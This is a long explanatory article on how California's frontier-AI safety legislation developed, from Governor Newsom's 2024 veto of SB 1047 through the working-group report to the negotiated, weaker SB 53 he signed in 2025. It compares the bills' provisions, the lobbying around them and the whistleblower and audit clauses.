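# Gavin Newsom and Scott Wiener on frontier AI law, from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

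## Why did Newsom veto SB 1047, and how did Wiener answer?

California is home to many of the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024 and 2025 its legislature passed two bills that State Senator Scott Wiener wrote to reduce the risk that such models contribute to a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Congress had passed no comparable law, which made agreement between the two men, both San Francisco Democrats, more important.

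Newsom was mayor of San Francisco from 2004 to 2011 and became governor in 2019. Before SB 1047, he had mostly promoted AI while telling state agencies to study it. In September 2023 he issued an executive order on generative AI. The order brought UC Berkeley and Stanford into a formal partnership with two state agencies, The Daily Californian reported in *Newsom issues AI executive order in partnership with CDSS, HAI* (2023). It also led to a summit of industry, labour and academic leaders in May 2024, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024).

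Wiener served on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors before he entered the State Senate in 2016. He was more willing than Newsom to regulate technology companies. He wrote California's 2018 net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and saw SB 1047 as a continuation of that work.

### How a bill reaches the governor

A California bill must pass both the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly. If the second house amends it, the first must approve the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature, but he cannot rewrite it. In 2024 lawmakers had until 31 August to pass bills and Newsom had until 30 September to decide on them, as the news site PYMNTS noted.

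When the governor vetoes a bill, he returns it to the house where it started, with a message giving his reasons. The bill then becomes law only if two-thirds of each house votes to override the veto. That takes 27 votes in the Senate, the number listed beside each returned bill in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024).

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

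The bill was about "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also took in harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other harms of similar gravity. A developer would have had to:

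- write a safety and security protocol before training began, setting out its tests and safeguards, and publish a redacted copy;
- be able to shut down promptly the training, the model and every copy under its control (the "kill switch");
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check its compliance;
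- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The bill also protected employees who told the state about serious risks, even risks from models too small for its other rules.

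SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor, to approve the detailed regulations. It would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if a future state budget funded it.

### Passage and lobbying

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Democrats such as Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin were among the opponents. Within weeks, Newsom signed Irwin's own bill on disclosing AI training data. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won. The bill history copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence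 Models Act* (2024) ends with the veto still awaiting consideration in the Senate.

The Assembly had amended the bill on 19 and 22 August. Wiener made concessions after hearing from academics, startups and developers, including the AI company Anthropic. KQED reported in *California Blinks* that he gave up a planned oversight division in the state's technology department and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. However, under the final text the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before anyone came to harm.

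The concessions did not quiet the opposition. On 15 August eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom against the bill. House Science Committee Democrats list the signers, who included Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat. They were worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In a passage quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they argued that developers could not be expected to control everything users did with such products. Wiener had already answered an earlier letter from Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), where he called innovation and public safety "complementary".

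Industry groups also wrote to the governor. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), warned that uncertain liability would drive developers elsewhere. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed Wiener's bill, and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry urged Newsom in a letter to sign it.

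On 17 September, Newsom told an audience at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that the bill had "created its own weather system". He said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. In an interview with the paper that month, he called it one of those rare bills "where it depends on who the last person on the call was". He vetoed it on 29 September.

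### The veto message and Wiener's reply

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of Wiener's case but rejected the bill's design. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only law might well be justified while Congress did nothing.

Wiener replied the same day in a statement his office published as *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He did not answer Newsom's objections one by one, and the bill's text is a better response to some of them than anything he said that day.

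Newsom first asked whether the law should select models by the money and computation behind them or by the risks they pose, and warned that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied that Newsom was contradicting himself by faulting a bill that "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Newsom's objection had some basis in the bill's text. A state agency could have revised the computation threshold every year from 2027, but the bill itself set the $100 million cost floor, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less.

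It was still an odd reason for a veto, because the threshold spared startups and universities. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier of a "chilling effect" on smaller developers. Mowshowitz did not believe that a broader bill would have had a better chance. He was guessing at Newsom's thinking, but the guess is plausible because the veto message did not propose a lower threshold.

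Newsom also objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener responded that the companies' safety commitments were voluntary and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful systems with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Wiener had the stronger argument. A partial law can mislead people, but Newsom had no more complete one ready. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, on matters such as deepfakes, watermarks and performers' digital likenesses. None of the bills listed in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) required a frontier developer to plan for catastrophic harm. The closest was SB 896, which required the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to analyse threats to critical infrastructure.

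Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of where people use an AI system. A small model may help run an electrical grid while a large one answers customer-service questions, but SB 1047 would have covered only the large one. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Wiener's statement did not directly address this objection. He told KQED that he had in mind harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the grid or building a chemical weapon.

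Newsom was right that the bill's duties did not vary with how a model was used. But they fell on developers and the operators of large computing clusters, so a business that used a finished model for customer service would have owed nothing. Whether the duties should have varied with use depends on the stage at which someone can prevent the harm. Mowshowitz argued that rules on use do not bind terrorists or hostile states, and that a developer cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download. That argument is hard to answer for the weapons and infrastructure attacks that SB 1047 listed. Newsom's approach is better suited to problems the bill did not try to address, such as errors in medical software.

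Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how models are developing and what risks follow. Lofgren, who had been making a similar demand, repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* that any framework should rest on "empirical data". Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped craft the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd".

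Wiener's reply relied on authority. The support of Hinton and Bengio showed that well-informed people took the risks seriously, but it was not the analysis Newsom wanted. Wiener also cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI reaching dangerous groups. Newsom could fairly ask for more than opinion, but SB 1047 would itself have produced evidence. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to consider guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose evidence-based work Newsom praised in his veto message.

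### Did Newsom's office object before the veto?

Wiener said that Newsom's office had not given him its input while he could still change the bill. In his statement, he wrote that he "would have welcomed this input from his office during the legislative process". He told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office as the bill went through the two houses. He contrasted this with his meetings with opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors.

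This is one side's account. Newsom mentioned no earlier contact with Wiener in his veto message or the accompanying announcement. PYMNTS had noted in August that he typically did not comment on pending bills, but he could still have called Wiener privately.

Any motive beyond Newsom's stated reasons has to be inferred. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have thought a veto was safer. Mowshowitz thought that concern for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambition explained the decision better than the veto message did. Neither offered evidence from inside the governor's office.

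### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three academics to help the state develop what he called workable guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. He wanted them to provide the analysis he had found missing from SB 1047, and he promised to keep working with the legislature in its next session.

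In December 2024, the three co-leads described their assignment in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024). The group released its final report in June 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

Google told Axios that it looked forward to working with the governor's initiative. Mowshowitz was suspicious of it and saw the choice of Li, who had recently launched an AI startup, as a sign that investors had won Newsom over. Though angry at the veto, Wiener said he was keen to work with the group during the 2025 session so that California could adopt adequate safeguards before a catastrophe occurred.

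## How did the governor's own report shape SB 53?

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, just over three months after the veto. By March it contained only two parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and protection for employees who warn of serious risks. It also required developers to give staff an anonymous way to report such risks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described the bill as a "slimmed down version" of the one Newsom had vetoed. The Senate later passed it 37 to 0.

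At an Assembly hearing on 16 July, Wiener explained why SB 53 had started small. He said his office had made clear early in the year that "we were awaiting the report" of the working group, and that, because of the veto, he had to "make sure that the Administration is going to be on board" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

Wiener did not say why he began with these two parts, but they were probably the least controversial. A co-sponsor of the bill said at the hearing that CalCompute had enjoyed "nearly universal support" in 2024, and the California Chamber of Commerce had taken no position on the Senate version. Starting with these parts let Wiener move a bill through the Senate while he waited.

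### The working-group report

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, under the three co-leads Newsom had named. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final text on 17 June. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the draft's reviewers. Wiener told the hearing that the group also included one of SB 1047's most vocal opponents, whom he did not name.

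*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers principles but "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". The working group drew the principles from published research, AI companies' own safety documents and the history of other industries. Tobacco companies, for example, had suppressed research on smoking, and energy companies had not fully shared what they knew about climate change. The group concluded that the state should use developers' expertise but have outsiders check their claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

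The working group's advice on transparency began with what companies did not disclose. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks, 31% about how they reduced those risks, and 15% about their models' effects after release. The group wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how their models are used afterward. It expected this to cost little because companies already produce much of the information for themselves.

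The group did not think disclosure was enough, because developers do not fully understand their own models. It also wanted independent researchers to test the models. Many companies' terms of service forbid this testing, so the group favoured a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The working group pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that lawmakers consider wider protection. It also recommended starting with a short list of harms that developers would have to report and users could report voluntarily. The state would revise the list as it learned more.

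### The July amendments

Wiener published an outline of the amendments soon after the report came out. He announced them in full on 9 July, shortly after the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a federal budget bill. His office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new provisions "draw on" the working group's recommendations, and Wiener called the bill "a work in progress".

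The amended text of 8 July covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident or scheme. The harm had to involve a dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading human control.

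Each developer would have to publish a safety framework for these risks and follow it, but the state would not set the framework's standards. Wiener told the hearing, "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". SB 53 left out SB 1047's kill switch, Board of Frontier Models and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

The table compares the working group's advice with the text of 8 July.

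| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 on 8 July 2025 | Compared with SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish how the company assesses and reduces risks | Publish and follow a safety framework | Kept the framework, dropped the limits on release |
| Testing before release | Publish results, and say how independent outside testers were and what access they had | Publish all of this in a transparency report with each new model | New |
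| Use inside the company | Oversee internal use as well as released models | Publish assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | New duty to publish |
| Training data and later use | Publish information on both | No clause | Not in SB 1047 either |
| Incidents | Require reports from developers and accept them from users | Developers report to the attorney general within 15 days; the public may also report | Kept, with a longer deadline than 72 hours; public reports new |
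| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting warnings about risks that break no law | Protect employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks or violations | Kept |
| Third-party assessment | Encourage independent testing and protect the researchers | Disclose any use of outside assessors; no audit or safe harbor | Dropped the annual audit |
| Who is covered | Do not rely on computing power alone; allow the measure to change | Computing power alone; the attorney general may redefine coverage from 2027 | Kept the 10²⁶ figure, dropped the $100 million cost test |
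| CalCompute | Outside the report's scope | Plan a public computing cluster | Kept |

### Did SB 53 follow the report?

After the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* described it as one that "enacts recommendations" of the working group. That is accurate if it means some of the recommendations. It does not show that the ideas came from the report. SB 1047 had already contained a published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the working group existed. (Legislators later edited the whistleblower clauses heavily, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.)

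The clearest sign of direct influence is in a less noticed clause of the July draft. The working group had named three practical tests for any threshold: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Under that clause, the attorney general had to weigh nearly the same three points when redefining who was covered. The transparency reports also followed the working group closely, including the details about outside testers.

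The bill's largest omission was the "verify" part of "trust but verify". The working group's summary named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The bill's opening findings repeated that sentence almost word for word but left out third-party evaluations.

Bennett (2025) wrote in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* that the bill did "not yet" address this part of the report. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments on 16 July. Under them, a developer would need an annual third-party audit from 2030 of whether it had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was clear enough to check. The delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

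The new audit only partly matched the working group's advice. The group had listed third-party auditing among the lessons of its case studies, but its detailed advice was about independent researchers who test the models themselves and have no commercial ties to the developer. An auditor under SB 53 would work for the developer and check whether it followed its own rules, and the bill still gave independent researchers no safe harbor.

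The Chamber of Commerce opposed even this, and its witness, Ronak Daylami, told the hearing that "no one understands this technology better than our own developers". The working group had accepted that developers know the most, but found that their knowledge was not enough.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the committee's other changes, which adopted more of the report's ideas. Developers would have to publish the capability levels at which they consider a model dangerous, and report within 24 hours any incident that posed an imminent threat. The attorney general would publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. The kill switch returned in a much weaker form, requiring a developer only to disclose whether it could shut its models down.

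Business groups argued that the bill still departed from the report. Their best point was about "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. The working group had told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk did not compare models with older tools. Bennett replied that the listed capabilities had previously required expert knowledge. That is a fair defence of the clause on weapons, but a weak defence of the clause on models that "assist in a cyberattack", because ordinary software can also do that.

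The same groups warned that detailed disclosures would help attackers, and quoted the working group's caution about publishing specific vulnerabilities. This argument was less convincing, because the bill let developers redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity or public safety.

### Computing power as a threshold

The working group largely shared Newsom's doubts about selecting models by cost and computing power. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". They explained that computing power is a poor guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how people use a model. Better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less computing, and newer models gain some of their ability from computing done after training, while they answer a question.

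However, the report did not reject computing power as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training a model, and established methods exist for measuring it. The report suggested that it might work best as an easy first filter for identifying developers that deserve a closer look. It also described the dollar cost of training as hard to compare between developers, which counted against SB 1047's $100 million test.

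The 8 July draft therefore conflicted with the report by using computing power alone. Its threshold resembled a first filter in one respect, because a developer above it could exclude particular models from its safety framework if it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. But the developer, not the state, would do that second check.

The committee then added a second condition, that a developer must have more than $100 million in annual revenue. This answered the objection to using computing power alone, but the working group had also warned against general tests of company size because small companies can build powerful models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The group did accept revenue limits meant to protect startups, and Wiener told the hearing that he did not want to "sweep up startups".

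The revenue test made sense for that purpose, but it did not address Newsom's worry about dangerous smaller models, because adding a second condition can only reduce the number of developers covered. If the attorney general found that smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, he could only propose legislation.

### The other veto objections

The working group responded most fully to Newsom's demand for evidence. It argued that lawmakers need not wait for harm before acting, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It also listed changes since the veto. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that one model passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out the need for them.

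The report differed somewhat from the analysis Newsom had requested. His working group made no forecast of its own and recorded that experts disagreed, with some expecting society-wide harm within months and others not for decades. Newsom had cited the lack of evidence as a reason to veto SB 1047, but the group treated it as a reason to pass laws requiring disclosure and incident reports, which would produce better evidence.

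The working group responded more cautiously to Newsom's warning about a false sense of security. It agreed that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, so it wanted outside checks. The same criticism applied to SB 53 before the committee added audits.

The working group said little about Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where people use AI. It understood his request for the report to be mainly about frontier models and did not address most specific uses. It thought a threshold based on a model's actual impact was promising, but noted that developers may not know how people use their models, especially open ones.

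### What Wiener gained

Wiener said he wanted a bill "the Governor can be proud of". Newsom would have found it awkward to dismiss proposals from experts he had chosen himself, and much harder to repeat that the bill lacked evidence. Any suggestion that Wiener used the report to put pressure on him is an inference, because Wiener did not describe it that way. The report also gave Wiener a reason to drop SB 1047's most disputed duties without conceding that they had been wrong. He told the hearing that he still thought requiring safety testing had been reasonable.

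The report's effect on the wider debate is easier to document. The Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments that would bring SB 53 closer to the report, so the argument was now partly about how to carry out the working group's advice. Jacqui Irwin, who had not supported SB 1047, voted for SB 53 in committee but urged Wiener to make sure Newsom could support it too. She also complained that members had been given only about a week to digest the new material.

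Relying on the report also let opponents quote it against Wiener wherever the bill departed from it. But a month after the report came out, while he could still change the bill, he told the committee that engagement with the administration "has begun". He said he had lacked that engagement in 2024.

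## What was bargained away before Newsom signed SB 53?

SB 53 was at its strongest after the Assembly privacy committee amended it in July 2025. In late August and early September, legislators dropped the third-party audit requirement, protected far fewer whistleblowers and lowered the maximum fine. Most of their other changes also favoured developers, although a few brought more companies under the law.

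### Two rounds of amendments

On 20 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, a list of bills that cost the state money. The committee decides in private which of them go forward. The file held about 260 other bills that month, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The committee passed SB 53 by 11 votes to 1 on 29 August, with amendments that appeared in print on 2 September. The amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million a year to $500 million. They probably also removed the audits, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection no longer mentions in its summary of this version. This version still gave contractors whistleblower protection and let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered.

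A much larger rewrite on 5 September removed both of those provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held one more hearing on 11 September and passed the new text by 12 to 1. In its analysis for that hearing, the committee listed 13 significant changes since July, which it said were meant "to address opposition concerns". It listed the groups that opposed the bill but did not say which had asked for which change. It also warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

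The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some press accounts gave the Assembly vote as 57 to 7, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) recorded 45 to 7. Assembly members can add their votes after a roll call, which probably explains the different counts.

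### What the final law requires

The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
- report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days, and alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
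- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith;
- refrain from silencing or punishing the whistleblowers whom the law protects.

A developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Its report on each new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

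The attorney general can sue developers that break these rules. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, if the state budget funds it.

The table compares the law with the draft as the privacy committee amended it on 16 July.

| Subject | July draft | Signed law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2030 | None | Weaker |
| Maximum fine | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, depending on the violation; $10 million for repeating the most serious kind | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Lower at the top, but possibly higher for minor violations |
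| Protected whistleblowers | All employees and corporate officers, plus contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Much narrower |
| Trade secrets | Developers may redact them if they explain why and keep the full text for five years | The same | None |
| Revenue test | Over $100 million; smaller developers exempt | Over $500 million for the full duties; lighter duties for smaller frontier developers | Mixed |
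| Casualty threshold for catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, lowered from 100 on 16 July | More than 50 | Wider than the first July text |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | Less public |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Slower |

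### How much did the changes matter?

Losing the audits mattered most. The attorney general can fine a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework, but no outsider will regularly check whether it does. The developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but the law does not require it to hire any. The loss made no immediate difference because the audits would not have begun until 2030.

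The July draft's disclosure rule on shutdown, the last trace of SB 1047's kill switch, also disappeared. The final list of subjects for a safety framework includes incident response but not shutdown.

The July draft reserved the $10 million fine for a developer that knowingly broke the law more than once in a way that put lives at risk. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press described a tenfold cut in the penalty for an event that kills or injures 50 people, and calculated the new maximum at $20,000 per life, but the tenfold cut applied only to repeat violations.

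The fines are also for breaking the law's own rules, such as by failing to file a report, not for the deaths themselves. Senator Scott Wiener said publicly before the signing that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

The cut still weakened the law against a company that treats fines as a business cost. By comparison, SB 1047 would have allowed a $10 million fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing to train.

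The rewrite also removed protections for developers. The July draft capped the fine for an unknowing, harmless violation at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to fix it. The final law has a single maximum, and business groups complained that a paperwork error might now cost $1 million. That is unlikely, because the fine depends on the violation's severity.

Raising the revenue threshold had less effect than it seems. The Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that met the final thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million would be exempt from the safety framework requirement, but those below $100 million would now have some duties, whereas they had none under the July draft. These new duties did a little to address Newsom's 2024 complaint about dangerous smaller models, but only for models that passed the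 computing threshold.

The lower casualty threshold widened the law, because an event that threatened 60 people would now count. Press accounts date this change to September, but it already appears in the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published for its July hearing. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 "seems like a lot".

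The September rewrite reversed part of this gain. The July version counted deaths from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct", and business groups objected to the last two. The final law counts only deaths from a single incident, so it may not cover a series of smaller attacks.

Two other changes to the definition of catastrophic risk addressed the argument that SB 53 ignored what people could already do without AI. The definition now excludes information available in much the same form from another public source. It also covers only models that carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, whereas an earlier version covered any model that could "assist in a cyberattack".

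The first change brought the bill closer to the working group's advice on marginal risk. The second went too far, because the definition would probably not cover a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a model, even though that could cause as much damage as a model acting alone.

The redaction rules did not change after July, although critics often list them among the concessions. The concession came earlier, in the move from SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general see the full text, to SB 53, which gives the state no such right. Business groups also tried and failed to end the duty to explain redactions.

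### The whistleblower dispute

Without audits, the state will depend more on employees to find out whether a developer follows its framework, which makes the cuts to whistleblower protection more serious. The final law does not protect contractors who test models for dangerous abilities, though the July version of the bill would have. It also does not protect engineers whose jobs do not include managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

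Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the San Francisco Public Press the clearest explanation for this. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do to their reputations and trade secrets. Gandhi partly agreed with the companies and thought protecting too many people would invite abuse.

The companies publicly asked for less than they got. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to calling contractors "employees", but suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both contractors and employees. The September text created a similar term, "covered employee", but left contractors out.

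Two groups that had supported earlier versions were unhappy. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, found the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if this was the only AI safety law California ever passed, it was "nowhere near good enough".

They also disagreed with Wiener about what an employee may report. The Public Press concluded that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt, and Rosenberg said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to qualify for protection earlier. When a reporter asked Wiener about this in November 2025, he replied, "I think it would be before or after."

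Wiener was right. The law protects an employee who reports a developer's activities with reasonable cause to believe that they pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt or prove that the disaster will happen. The law also protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53's rules.

The critics were right that the danger must be extreme. This part of the law doesn't protect an employee who warns that a model might kill ten people, unless the developer has also broken one of the law's rules. Existing California law protects any employee who reports a breach of state or federal law, so staff outside safety roles should still be able to report a violation of SB 53. But they have no protection for warning about a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, which was the gap the working group had identified.

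Wiener exaggerated when he called the law "a very bold new step" for protecting some warnings about lawful conduct. The Public Press pointed out that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways and California's law on health care already protect such warnings, and that they protect more people.

### What is known about the talks

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

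Wiener's staff would not say who asked for which edit. "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions," a spokesperson wrote. Wiener said on 17 September, four days after the final vote, that he could not recall many of the details. When the Public Press requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but, citing a legal exemption, no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

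Letters from the trade groups are the best evidence of what business wanted. In July the groups asked for less detailed disclosures, an intent requirement for false statements, and limits on the attorney general's power to decide who was covered. They got much of this. They also opposed basing coverage on a developer's revenue, but the legislature kept that test and raised the threshold. The letters show which changes the groups liked, but can't prove that the groups caused any particular one.

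Nobody has documented a specific request from Newsom, but one group of changes increased his administration's role. The September rewrite sent incident reports to Cal OES instead of the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor. It also made the Department of Technology, another agency under the governor, responsible for advising on the law's scope.

Cost may have played a part. The attorney general's department had said it needed about $2 million a year, which its existing budget could not cover. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Cal OES might also need a few million dollars a year, so the move may not have saved much. The governor's office plausibly wanted these changes, but this is a guess.

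### Where the companies stood

Anthropic supported the final bill. In a letter to legislators, it praised Wiener and Newsom for their leadership and contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It argued that a legal duty would stop competitors from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes to gain an advantage. That is a sound argument for the law, but Anthropic also said it already followed most of the rules, which suggests that the law would not require much new work from it.

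The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They wanted more time to investigate incidents, 60 days to correct violations, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also thought existing whistleblower law was enough.

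The San Francisco Public Press reported that Google took no public position and that Meta started a political fund to resist AI regulation. In a letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international rules as complying with the state's. SB 53 partly grants this request by letting Cal OES accept a federal standard in place of the law's own rules, but only if that standard is at least as strict.

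SB 53 faced much less organised opposition than SB 1047 had. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents of SB 53 in September 2025, whereas 165 companies and organisations had registered against SB 1047 in 2024.

### Did the changes hollow out the bill?

The Public Press argued that lobbying had stripped SB 53 of much of its force, and compared it with New York's RAISE Act. The bill New York's legislature approved set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave state officials more access to redacted material. The paper later reported that OpenAI and an industry-funded political group had lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to bring that bill into line with SB 53, which suggests that SB 53 did not worry them much.

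Wiener defended SB 53 as a way to protect both the public and the industry. At the hearing on 11 September, Assemblymember Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked how legislators could know it would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction from lawmakers, and that "this bill is very light touch". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, defended the bill's modest aims by saying that nobody yet knew what the main harms would be, so a law that produced evidence would help legislators choose better rules later.

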